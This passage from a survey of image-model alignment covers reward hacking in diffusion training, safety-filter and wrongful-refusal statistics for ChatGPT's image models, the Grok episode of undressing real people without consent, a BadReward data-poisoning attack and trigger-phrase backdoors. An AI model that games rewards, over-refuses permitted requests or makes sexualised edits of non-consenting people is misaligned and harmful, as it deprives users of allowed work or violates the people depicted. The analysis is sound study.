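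Some newer methods adjust the penalty as training proceeds. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ties the penalty's strength to the reward, so that the model can learn quickly at first but is less able to exploit the reward later. The method also avoids storing the path to each picture. Like Diffusion-DPO, it estimates how much more probable finished pictures have become. It then trains the model so that differences between these estimates within a group match the differences in reward. Using differences cancels the unknown constant $Z(c)$.

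### Combined rewards

A second reward can penalise flaws that the first does not measure. For FLUX, adding CLIP similarity to the HPS reward turned the fall in GenEval score into a small gain. Xue and colleagues calculate the advantage for each reward separately and then add the advantages, so that a reward with a larger scale doesn't dominate.

Combining rewards corrects a fault only if at least one of them detects it. HPS and GDino together gave Janus-Pro better average ratings than either did alone, but neither reliably recognises a misshapen racket, and the distortions remained. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised the large model's realism on WISE from 0.47 to 0.66 but lowered its attractiveness from 0.65 to 0.58. Some of the earlier attractiveness had probably come from exaggerated colour.

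Average scores can also make a combination look better than it is, because some pictures may gain on one reward and others on another. Ba and colleagues therefore count how many pictures score higher than the original model's on every reward. With their method, 48% did so on two rewards, but only 17% on four. Human raters still preferred its results nearly 80% of the time, so a picture doesn't have to score higher on every reward to be better.

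### Small differences and pairwise rewards

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO's own formula can contribute to reward hacking. If four pictures have CLIPScores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369 give the same advantages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even though differences that small may be noise.

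Their method, SLAS, removes this division within each group and raises the difference from the group's mean, $\Delta_i = r_i - \mu$, to a power:

$$A_i = \operatorname{sign}(\Delta_i)\,|\Delta_i|^{1+\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the best picture in the first group has an advantage of $0.015^2 = 0.000225$, a hundred times that of the best picture in the second group ($0.0015^2$). SLAS then rescales the advantages over the whole training batch, which keeps the small values from slowing learning and preserves the ratio between the groups.

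FLUX scored 0.54 on GenEval after DanceGRPO and 0.67 after SLAS, with the same rewards and settings for both methods. The DanceGRPO run doesn't seem unusually weak, since Xue and colleagues reported a similar score of 0.561 after training on HPS alone. Untuned FLUX already scores about 0.66, so on this test SLAS mostly prevented a drop in the score.

Pref-GRPO addresses the same problem by having a judge compare the pictures in a group two at a time instead of scoring each one. Wang and colleagues describe these pairwise rewards as a more stable signal. If two pictures are almost equally good, the judge's choices should vary and largely cancel out over many comparisons. But a judge with a consistent bias, such as always preferring the brighter picture, would still push the model towards brighter pictures.

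## 2025 to 2026: image generation inside language models

Stable Diffusion produces a picture from any prompt, however unclear or harmful. In ChatGPT, a language model reads the request first. It can ask the user for details, write a fuller prompt, or decline in writing, and another model can check the finished picture. OpenAI first connected ChatGPT to an image generator in 2023, by letting it send prompts to DALL-E 3, a separate diffusion model. In March 2025, OpenAI moved image generation into GPT-4o itself.

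Users can now revise a picture through conversation. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), a user gives a cat a detective's hat, turns the scene into a video game and then asks for a wider view, and the cat stays recognisable. OpenAI claims that GPT-4o can handle 10 to 20 objects in a prompt, while other systems struggle with five to eight. But its sample grid of 16 objects was the best of five attempts, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. Users have less control over the wording of prompts. According to Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide*, ChatGPT may change a prompt before generating the image, especially if the prompt is long or lacks description.

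### What draws the picture

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes GPT-4o's image generation as autoregressive, unlike DALL-E, which is a diffusion model. One sample image in the launch post shows a whiteboard diagram that leads from tokens through a transformer and diffusion to pixels. The user's prompt asked for that diagram, so it does not necessarily show the system's design.

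Zhang and colleagues list Nexus-Gen, BLIP-3o and BAGEL as research models that combine an autoregressive vision-language model with a diffusion decoder, and they built SafeEditor on Nexus-Gen. Janus-Pro is autoregressive, and xAI said the same of Aurora, the image model it added to its chatbot Grok in December 2024. OpenAI's system cards for its 2026 image models don't disclose the design. Google's card for Nano Banana 2, released in February 2026, gives the length of the image output in tokens but doesn't explain how the model turns those tokens into pixels.

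The design affects which training methods apply. An autoregressive model gives the exact probability of its image tokens, so RLHF and DPO work as they do for text. In a mixed model, this is true only of the language-model part. Training the decoder still requires the approximations developed for diffusion models.

### GPT-4o's layers of protection

GPT-4o's safeguards can block an image request at three points. The chat model may decline the request. If the model calls the image tool, classifiers check the text and any uploaded images and can stop generation. After generation, other classifiers check the image for child sexual abuse material, and a multimodal reasoning model checks it against OpenAI's policies. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to work directly from written safety rules and used it during development to find ambiguities in those rules.

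OpenAI measured how often the system avoided unsafe output and how often it avoided refusing a request that its policies allow. It ran each test with and without the chat model's refusals:

| Test prompts | Chat model can refuse | No unsafe output | No wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| From outside testers | No | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| From outside testers | Yes | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Written by a model | No | 96.9% | 89.9% |
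| Written by a model | Yes | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Based on real use | No | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Based on real use | Yes | 93.2% | 99.3% |

On the outside testers' prompts, the chat model's refusals prevented 16 unsafe outputs and caused 85 more wrongful refusals per 1,000 conversations, if both rates are shares of the same conversations. Wrongful refusals rose most for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, from 8.3% to 20.5%. On prompts based on real use, the refusals changed each rate by only 0.3 percentage points. OpenAI had chosen those prompts from its safety categories, so their unsafe rate of about 7% doesn't apply to ChatGPT's pictures as a whole.

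OpenAI accepted more false positives to protect children. At launch, it didn't allow users to edit uploaded photographs of children, which it identified with a classifier. In a test that included 1,113 photorealistic pictures of children, the classifier found about 1,080 of them (97% recall) but also wrongly flagged about 270 other pictures (80% precision). OpenAI had tuned it to treat borderline cases as children, so a young-looking adult may be unable to edit a photograph of themselves.

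### Fewer forbidden subjects

OpenAI changed its rules along with the model. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) describes a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to preventing real-world harm. Jang, who then led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, gives the example of requests to make a person in a picture look heavier. The model used to refuse these, which implied that being heavy was offensive. The new policy also allowed hateful symbols in educational or critical contexts, and violence in fiction.

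OpenAI had tried to stop the DALL-E models from drawing public figures at all. GPT-4o could draw adult public figures, subject to rules against sexual, violent and hateful images, and anyone who objected could opt out. Jang defended the opt-out list by arguing that OpenAI shouldn't decide who is important enough to deserve protection. She also argued that developers tend to overlook the jokes, lessons and satire that a broad ban prevents.

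The opt-out puts the burden on the person depicted, who has to know it exists. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) pointed to the many pictures of public figures and remarked that politicians seemed either to have chosen not to opt out or not to know they could. OpenAI was stricter about artists and added a refusal for requests to imitate a living artist's style.

### Who appeared in GPT-4o's pictures

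OpenAI also compared the people in GPT-4o's pictures with those in DALL-E 3's, using prompts such as "a doctor" that leave gender and race open:

| Pictures of individuals | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |

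GPT-4o improved more on race than on gender. Women made up 21% of its images on average, but 54% of prompts produced only one gender. If every prompt had produced women 21% of the time, the chance of a prompt's 20 images all showing men would be $0.79^{20}$, or about 1%. The model must therefore have depicted some descriptions almost always as men and probably others almost always as women.

OpenAI also tested for the kind of historically inaccurate images of people that had embarrassed Google with Gemini in 2024. When a prompt's context implied who should appear, as with "the founding fathers", GPT-4o matched expectations 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL-E 3. If a user specifies other attributes, OpenAI wants the model to follow them even when the result is historically wrong.

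### ChatGPT Images 2.0 and its successor

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026, with a "thinking" mode that can search the web and reason about a request before drawing. Its layers of protection are similar to GPT-4o's, but OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) shows how much each one contributes. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures and generated pictures from them. It ran an automatic grader on each picture ten times, then checked which of the bad ones its filters would have caught.

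| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share of those caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share of those caught by either filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Bad pictures that passed both, out of all generated | 0.87% | 0.84% |

With thinking mode on, the model produced forbidden pictures less than a third as often. OpenAI attributes this to training the model to turn harmful requests into safe ones, as its chat models do. The model can thus refuse part of a request and still produce a picture, for example by showing the aftermath of a battle instead of a mutilated body.

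But the share of bad pictures that would have reached the user hardly changed, because the filters missed a larger fraction of those that remained. These may have been subtler cases that both the model and the filters miss, so the gains from separate layers can't simply be added together. Thinking mode still helps users, because it can return a usable picture where standard mode's would have been blocked.

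Accurate lettering and diagrams also created a danger that the early diffusion models hardly posed. OpenAI asked Images 2.0 for infographics that could help a novice make dangerous substances such as toxins. A bioweapons expert judged a few of them accurate enough to possibly help. OpenAI then applied its safeguards for models with high biological capability, including a filter for such images.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI followed this with ChatGPT Images 2.5, which comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) compares both with 2.0 on prompts designed to break OpenAI's rules. Unsafe images got through in 1.09% of cases with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with 2.0, but the differences were not statistically significant.

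The results differ greatly between kinds of harm. With Sunburst, 87.7% of the hate prompts led to a safe picture, and the filters blocked 11.9%. For sexual prompts, only 10.4% led to a safe picture, and the filters blocked 89.1%, leaving the user with no picture. Some of those blocks happened before generation, so the figures don't show what the model would have drawn.

OpenAI also tested 2.5 on biology and hacking questions written for language models, by telling it to draw a picture containing its reasoning and answer. Neither version reached OpenAI's threshold for high capability, though the company kept the biological safeguards. The system cards for 2.0 and 2.5 give no figures on gender or race, so they don't show whether the imbalance in GPT-4o's pictures has shrunk.

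### Google's Nano Banana 2.1

Google built its current image model, Nano Banana 2.1, on the language model Gemini 3.6 Flash and released it in October 2026, according to Sabah's *Google, görsel üretimde yeni bir çerçeve sunan "Nano Banana 2.1" modelini duyurdu* (2026). In November, Google added it to its image editor, Google Pics. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the model as less likely to make edits the user didn't request.

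Google mainly reports how often people prefer one model's pictures to another's. It uses Elo ratings, which are the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A lead of $d$ points means people choose the higher-rated model with probability $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$. Clubic's *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1* gives ratings from Google's own tests. For text-to-image generation, Nano Banana 2.1 scores 1,050 and Nano Banana 2 scores 990, so people would prefer the new model about 59% of the time. For keeping several characters consistent, the ratings are 1,106 and 978, so they would prefer it about 68% of the time.

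Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, shows that a language model's ability to think and look up facts helps most with images that must be factually accurate, such as diagrams. Letting the system think and search for text and images raised its rating for accurate infographics from 1,074 to 1,114, which corresponds to winning 56% of comparisons against the same system without those abilities. Its rating for overall preference rose only from 1,073 to 1,079, which is within the margin of error.

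The card gives less detail about safety. It lists data filtering, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback", and product-level filters, so Google combines the methods of DALL-E 2 and InstructGPT. But the card gives no rates of unsafe pictures or wrongful refusals. Google DeepMind's product page mentions tests of child safety and representation but doesn't report the results. Outsiders can compare how attractive the pictures from Google's and OpenAI's models are, but they can't use these documents to compare the models' safety.

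### Sexualised pictures of real people on Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a woman's photo with a request to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the edited picture publicly. Earlier in 2025, when OpenAI loosened its own rules, The Decoder had named xAI as a competitor with fewer restrictions on images.

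The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million pictures that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that 3 million of the total were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated the figure for children from about 100 pictures in the sample. The New York Times made a more cautious estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women among 4.4 million pictures over nine days.

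These estimates don't measure how many people were undressed without their consent. The campaign group included photorealistic pictures of anyone in underwear or swimwear and didn't examine the prompts, so its total may include pictures of invented people and of users who edited their own photographs. If only one in ten of its 3 million pictures showed a real person who had not agreed, there would still be 300,000 such pictures in eleven days.

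On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. Reuters then had nine reporters submit photographs of themselves and their colleagues to the Grok chatbot, often with a warning that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same prompts.

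Regulators acted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general began one on 14 January. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January over whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. In February, French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris, and the British and Irish data protection authorities started inquiries.

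The European Union also changed its law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 and bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Obeying the user and respecting the person depicted

Many of Grok's pictures passed the usual tests of image editing because they kept the face and background the same and changed the clothes as requested. Google advertises the same abilities in Nano Banana 2.1, which can make harmful edits more convincing as well as making harmless ones more useful. Prompt fidelity measures how well a model does what the user asks, and in these cases the user was causing the harm.

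Training on human preferences doesn't automatically fix this, because a reward model's score depends only on the request and the result. Suppose a woman uploads her own photograph and asks to see herself in a swimsuit, and a stranger uploads the same photograph with the same request. If both get the same picture, both pictures get the same score, although the woman consented only to the first.

A developer therefore needs either more information or a rule for the whole class of requests. OpenAI's ban on editing photographs of children was such a rule, and it also stopped parents from making harmless edits. A language model can sometimes get more information from the conversation, though users may lie about who is in a photograph. For Images 2.5, OpenAI analyses the uploaded picture and the prompt together to detect malicious edits, since either can look harmless by itself.

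In the Reuters test, reporters told Grok that the person had not consented, and it generated the image anyway. A language model that can interpret a request can protect the person depicted only if its developer has trained it to or has added a filter to its output.

Respecting the people depicted can't mean giving each of them a veto, because politicians could then suppress any cartoon of themselves. The case for obeying the user is strongest when the picture comments on someone's public conduct and nobody could mistake it for a photograph, and weakest when it is a realistic sexual picture of a private person. Such a picture can humiliate the person even if everyone knows it is fake, so the labels and watermarks that OpenAI and Google both use to identify generated images don't prevent this harm.

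### How much of the contrast remains

An image service of this kind can refuse in words, as a chat model does, but it also has chat models' faults, such as GPT-4o's wrongful refusals. When the chat model accepts a request, many of the older differences from language-model alignment remain. The model still has to choose details that the prompt left open, and GPT-4o still drew most people as male when their gender was unspecified.

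An open-weight image model run on its own has none of this protection. It has no conversation that could show who is in a photograph or why the user wants to change it. Concept erasure can make nudity rarer, but it targets subject matter and can't distinguish a consenting adult from a victim. The user can add a language model to check requests or pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that SafeEditor reduced unsafe output from Stable Diffusion 3.5, Janus-Pro and Show-o, three models that generate images in different ways. But a user who wants to undress someone in a photograph can leave SafeEditor out.

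## 2024 to 2026: how researchers define the term and which language-model ideas carry over

Grok closely followed users' instructions to undress people in photographs. Whether the results count as aligned depends on the definition, and image-model researchers use several, sometimes within one paper. *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) presents a way to improve "text-image alignment", the match between picture and prompt. Its review of earlier work also calls for alignment with users' preferences and with safety constraints.

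### Preferences, values and harm

In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe the aim of alignment as bringing diffusion models into line with human expectations and preferences. Given their example prompt, "A dog without its tail", an unaligned model may miss the detail the user asked for. Lamba and colleagues also include values, defining alignment as changing a model so that its outputs and behaviour adhere to "specified human preferences or values". Their definition covers following the prompt, producing attractive pictures and avoiding offensive or unsafe ones. They treat safety as the part of alignment that concerns preventing harm.

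Cai and colleagues use a narrower definition in Ethical-Lens. They judge value alignment on two dimensions, toxicity and bias. They measure prompt fidelity and attractiveness separately, as qualities that alignment should preserve.

The same picture can be well aligned under one of these definitions and badly aligned under another. If a user asks for "a wounded soldier on a battlefield, blood everywhere" and gets exactly that, the picture is well aligned with the user's expectations but badly aligned by a toxicity score. A program like Ethical-Lens might mask the wounds or generate a milder scene, which would disappoint the user. The averages that Cai and colleagues reported in 2024 show the same conflict. On one set of toxic prompts, Ethical-Lens improved Stable Diffusion XL's toxicity score by 21% but lowered its CLIPScore, a common measure of "text-image alignment", by 9%. Some of that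 drop is intentional, since a picture without the harmful content matches a harmful prompt less well.

A definition that includes both preferences and safety still needs an order of priority. *Next Steps for Human-Centered Generative AI* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2023) sets out three levels, in order: aligning with human values, assimilating the user's intentions, and augmenting human abilities. Values come first because some intentions are harmful. On this view, Grok's accuracy in following users' intentions doesn't make up for its failure to align with human values. But one group's values can conflict with another's. In the paper's example, cheap generated artwork helps a small business owner but may violate the rights of the artists whose work trained the model.

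All these definitions judge a model by what it does. *DETONATE* (2025) instead treats alignment as a property of the model's "internal geometry". It criticises preference training for not checking whether safe outputs occupy distinct, stable regions of the network's internal representations. By that standard, a model that had never produced a harmful picture could still be unaligned. Erased nudity returned after fine-tuning on Pokémon pictures, which is a good reason to look inside models. But separation between these regions is useful only if it predicts the model's later behaviour, so internal structure seems better as evidence of alignment than as its definition.

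The word "values" is no clearer in research on language models. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. In 82% of the papers, preferences were used in place of values, and 91% did not name a group whose values the model should follow. The difference between preferences and values matters for pictures like Grok's, because a user can prefer an edited photograph that the person in it never agreed to.

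The percentages are approximate, because pairs of annotators agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. The researchers found the papers by searching for work that cites four well-known articles on training with human feedback, including the one on InstructGPT. This probably raised the share of papers that rely on preferences.

### How much of the research concerns diffusion models

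Liu and colleagues' shares of alignment studies, 93.5% for language models and 6.5% for diffusion models, come from these counts:

| | Language models | Diffusion models | Diffusion share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 209,000 | 24,700 | 10.6% |
| Alignment papers | 8,300 | 573 | 6.5% |

Most of the imbalance comes from the difference in size between the two fields. About 4.0% of language-model papers concern alignment, compared with 2.3% of diffusion-model papers. If the rates had been equal at 4.0%, there would have been about 980 diffusion papers on alignment instead of 573, and they would still have made up only 10.6% of alignment papers across the two fields.

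The survey's footnote gives Google Scholar as the source and 15 January 2026 as the date, but no search terms, so the count is hard to check. The count also depends on the word "alignment". A paper on concept erasure may never use the word, and a paper on counting objects may use it only to mean prompt fidelity. The figure also isn't a share for image generation, because diffusion models produce video, audio and molecules as well, and some image models, such as Janus-Pro, don't use diffusion.

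### Ten ideas compared

The table compares chat models with image models that return only pictures.

| Idea | In a chat model | In an image model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following intent | Answers the request as the user meant it | Shows what the user asked for | Yes |
| Helpfulness | Helps with the user's task | Follows the prompt and looks good | In a narrower form |
| Harmlessness | Avoids abusive text and dangerous advice | Avoids harmful scenes and harmful uses of a picture | Yes, with different tests |
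| Honesty | Makes true statements and doesn't mislead | Is accurate where people rely on it, and doesn't pass for a record | In part (disputed) |
| Refusal | Declines in words | Draws something else | Changes |
| Fairness | Treats groups fairly across many answers | Shows groups fairly across many pictures | Yes |
| Pluralism | Can describe several views in one answer | Shows one scene per picture | Changes |
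| Reward hacking | Writes longer or more flattering answers | Exaggerates colour or repeats a style | Yes |
| Oversight | People and other models check answers | People and other models check pictures | Yes, and it is often easier |
| Hidden or misdirected goals | Could affect what the model says and does over time | Has little room to matter within one picture | No clear counterpart (disputed) |

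The differences between the two columns in likelihoods and starting noise come from diffusion, while those in refusal, honesty and pluralism come from the use of pictures. Lamba and colleagues describe language models that work by diffusion, such as LLaDA, which starts from fully masked text and fills in the masked tokens. Preference training for LLaDA has to estimate the probability of an answer, much as Diffusion-DPO does for pictures, but the model can still decline a request in words. An autoregressive image generator gives exact probabilities, but each of its pictures still shows only one scene.

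Some training methods transfer more easily than others. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have already adapted DPO and KTO for diffusion. But SimPO, which is derived from DPO, uses the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer as its reward, and this has no obvious equivalent in a series of denoising steps.

### Intent, help and harm

The idea of following intent carries over best from language models because both kinds of model receive incomplete requests. Chen and colleagues add that people don't always have a clear intention they could express in any form. Someone who asks for a logo may discover what they want only after seeing some they dislike. A model that is easy to correct serves that person better than one that follows the first prompt perfectly.

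Helpfulness has a narrower meaning for image models than for language models. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SafeEditor, give prompt fidelity and visual quality as examples of it. InstructGPT's standard was broader, since helping users sometimes means not doing what they literally asked. If a teacher asks for a diagram of the three chambers of the human heart, a helpful chat model will point out that there are four. An image model that draws three neat chambers has followed the prompt but given the teacher an inaccurate diagram.

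Harmlessness carries over as an aim, but researchers test for it in different ways. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), annotators rated each picture on a four-point scale in five categories of harm, based on how explicit it was and whether it seemed to "deliberately depict or promote" the content. A hateful symbol could be rated differently in a museum case than on a marcher's banner, for example. The annotators had to infer intent from the picture alone, and a picture generated from a vague prompt may not reflect anyone's intent.

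*FVH-Bench* (2026) instead tests how well a picture would support a particular harmful use. Its instructions to judges state that "a rough image may provide strong support", while a polished picture that lacks the harmful function provides none. A crooked but readable fake bank notice could therefore be rated more harmful than a polished one with illegible text. This test suits newer models, whose accurate text makes such uses possible.

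InstructGPT's developers had abandoned a similar question because it required too much guesswork. *FVH-Bench* limits the guesswork by requiring judges to assess the whole picture as it stands, including any visible warning, without assuming that someone will crop it or remove the warning. This makes the ratings more consistent, but a picture can pass because of a label that anyone could cut off.

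### Refusing by drawing something else

A written refusal lets users know that the system has declined their request. If an image model replaces a violent scene with a quiet field, users can't tell whether a safety rule changed the picture or the model failed to follow the prompt. They may keep rewording a request that the developer never meant to allow, or give up on one that is allowed.

Cai and colleagues see substitution as an advantage. Ethical-Lens is designed to keep as much of the request as it safely can, which they expect will keep users engaged and encourage more responsible prompts. But users can hardly learn from a change they don't notice, so the educational benefit probably requires an explanation next to the picture. Substitution also doesn't always mean fewer refusals. On the toxic prompts, DALL-E 3 blocked 10.2% of requests, while Stable Diffusion XL with Ethical-Lens blocked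 9.7% and Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Ethical-Lens blocked 18.3%.

### Several values, one scene

In both text and images, fairness in who appears is a property of many outputs taken together. Pluralism, the idea that people hold different values and that no single scale can rank them all, is harder to transfer from language models to image models. Researchers who study language models usually ask which values a model ranks highest, for example whether it puts achievement above kindness. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues ask how an image model depicts a value. The two questions differ because a model could treat success and kindness as equally important and still show every successful person behind a desk.

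Their results suggest that changing the people in the pictures isn't enough. For pictures of an influential person, the effective number of kinds of scene was 7.3 when the researchers counted differences in the person's appearance, but only 3.1 when they considered just the situation. Different people were doing the same few things, such as giving speeches and working in offices. Across all the positive values, 89% of pictures showed someone alone, and even for values concerned with other people's welfare, 63% did. Only 1.7% of pictures showed service or manual occupations.

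This was partly because most prompts took the form "a successful person". When the researchers asked for an image representing the value instead, the share of images showing a single person fell only from 90% to 78%.

They then had a language model write 20 descriptions of missing scenes for each of the 20 narrowest values, such as people of different ages celebrating at home. Adding these to the prompts raised FLUX.2's effective number of scenes from 3.3 to 18.7. Much of this gain follows from the design, because each set of 50 pictures contained two from each of the 20 descriptions and ten from the original prompt. If every description produced its own kind of scene and the ten pictures from the original prompt all looked alike, the effective number would already be 13.9. The experiment does show that FLUX.2 can draw a much wider range of scenes than it does by default, but someone or something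 has to choose the additional scenes, as the language model did here.

A service could instead learn which scenes each user prefers. That would respect differences between people, like the differences among annotators that a single reward averages out, but it would show each person only images of success that are already familiar to them.

### Reward hacking and oversight

Reward hacking carries over from language models almost unchanged, although the symptoms differ. Attackers can also exploit the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe BadReward, an attack that corrupts the reward model by adding seemingly harmless examples to the preference data, where they might pass individual review. The corrupted reward model then steers the image model towards harmful pictures.

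Oversight is often easier for images than for language-model output. A person can see in a second that a hand has six fingers, while checking a long program may take hours. The worry that people will no longer be able to judge the work of advanced language models hardly applies to a picture of a cat, though it does apply to a technical diagram that only an expert can check. Some faults also don't appear in the picture, such as the missing consent of the person it shows, and nobody can look through millions of pictures to find an imbalance among them.

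Developers therefore use other models as judges. In *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026), a model that both generates and interprets images judged 500 pictures for sexual, violent, shocking or self-harm content. It flagged about as many pictures as human judges did, and the researchers take this as support for letting the model label its own training data. Similar totals are weak evidence because the model and the human judges could have flagged different pictures. A model that learns from its own labels also can't discover a kind of harm that it doesn't recognise.

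Smart and colleagues call the broader trend "alignment without humans". Liu and colleagues warn that an AI judge's feedback can pass on its biases and lack variety. For images, a practical compromise is to have people check a random sample of the judge's decisions, which is quick and cheap.

### Can a picture be dishonest?

A picture of a collapsed bridge doesn't claim that any bridge has collapsed. It could illustrate a novel, an engineering course or a false news story. Someone who posts the same picture with the false caption "Lisbon, this morning" is lying. Honesty also usually means not contradicting one's own beliefs, and we don't have to assume that a diffusion model believes anything about bridges. On this view, honesty is a standard for the people who use pictures, not for the model.

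But people draw conclusions from pictures even without captions. Photographs have long served as records, so a realistic image suggests that the scene took place. Bar charts and labelled diagrams present information more directly, and that information can be wrong. A student who asks for a labelled diagram of the heart and gets one with an artery in the wrong place ends up with a false belief, even though nobody intended to deceive anyone.

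The objection about beliefs also applies to language models, so InstructGPT's developers checked whether the model's statements were true instead of whether it was honest. Images that people use for information can likewise be judged on accuracy, but this standard doesn't apply to a picture of something imaginary, such as a dragon.

The remedy for pictures that could pass for records is to make their origin clear. *FVH-Bench* has its judges imagine an ordinary viewer who can read the words in a picture but hasn't seen the prompt. This viewer can't know that the user asked for fiction, so a visible label makes a difference. Two government measures have taken a similar approach, and neither depends on whether a model can lie. Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, describe a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, that promoted watermarks and records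 of where content came from. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to label AI-generated content.

Labels don't replace accuracy, because a diagram with a misplaced artery can be correctly labelled "AI-generated". Accuracy and labelling together cover one part of honesty, which is not leaving people with false beliefs. Another part, reporting one's own beliefs, has no counterpart in a model that returns only pictures, but it applies when a language model describes the result. For example, a chatbot makes a false statement if it writes that a map is to scale when it isn't.

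### Hidden goals without dialogue or plans

Researchers who study language models worry that training could give a model a goal its developers didn't intend, and that the model might behave well in tests while pursuing that goal elsewhere. Liu and colleagues mention "misaligned internal goals" as a general risk of deep learning and write that diffusion models amplify such challenges. But the specific problems they list are noisy feedback, over-optimisation, brittle safety training and poisoned data, none of which concerns internal goals.

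There is a strong case that the worry about hidden goals doesn't apply to an ordinary image model. The model receives a prompt and some noise, runs perhaps 50 steps and stops. It keeps no memory of the picture, takes no other action and gets no information about what happens afterwards. A hidden goal matters because a system can give something up now to gain something later, and an ordinary image model has no chance to act after it finishes the picture. Reward hacking doesn't require a hidden goal. When FLUX drifts towards oily-looking pictures, a sufficient explanation is that training made the steps leading to those pictures more probable.

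The strongest opposing argument starts with reinforcement learning, which can make the series of denoising steps look purposeful. If someone painted over the third cup in an image halfway through generation, the model might well draw it again, and reaching the same end by a different route is one of the usual signs of a goal. Good behaviour in tests also doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. A poisoned model could look normal until a prompt contained a certain phrase, and erased content can return after harmless fine-tuning.

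These examples don't show that the model is hiding a goal of its own. Redrawing a cup is goal-directed only while the model generates that one picture. Behaviour triggered by a secret phrase is hidden, but it serves the attacker's goal. Developers should test for both problems, and looking inside the network, as *DETONATE* recommends, may help. These tests don't require assuming that the model has a hidden goal.

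The answer changes when the output is something other than a picture. Liu and colleagues cite work by Dong and colleagues, who used human feedback to guide a diffusion model that plans behaviour. A system that carries out such plans acts in the world over time, so a misdirected goal could do lasting damage. The same is true of a chat model that uses an image generator as a tool. The answer depends on whether the system keeps acting over time, much more than on whether it generates its output by removing noise.

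### Is controllability part of alignment?

Liu and colleagues leave sketches, masks and similar inputs out of their survey because these specify "*what* to generate" and don't concern how a model satisfies preferences. There are good reasons to exclude them. ControlNet is trained without human judgments of its results, and more control helps users with harmful intentions as much as anyone else. Control can therefore improve a model without making it better aligned.

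The opposing argument is that a sketch expresses what the user wants just as a sentence does. If drawing two cups instead of three is an alignment failure, then so is drawing a raised arm when the user's stick figure has it lowered. The survey's boundary is hard to defend here because the survey includes Attend-and-Excite, which makes a model draw an object that the prompt names, and opens with an illustration of the dog without a tail. Both concern what to generate. Chen and colleagues treat explicit controls as part of assimilating the user's intentions, one level above alignment with values, and they warn that too many controls can overwhelm people.

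Smart and colleagues mention controllability among the principles that some alignment researchers want models to follow. The word can cause confusion because, in the literature on language models, it generally means that people can oversee, correct or stop a system. Accepting poses and depth maps doesn't make an image model easier to oversee.

A model that accepts only text isn't misaligned when it gets the angle of an elbow wrong, because the user had no practical way to specify the angle. Adding a pose input makes the model more capable. Once the model has that input, following it is part of alignment with the user's intent, and ignoring it is the same kind of failure as ignoring the word "three" in a prompt. Whether the model should follow a user's input in a particular case is a separate question about values, which arose when Grok gave users excellent control over photographs but gave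 the people in them none.
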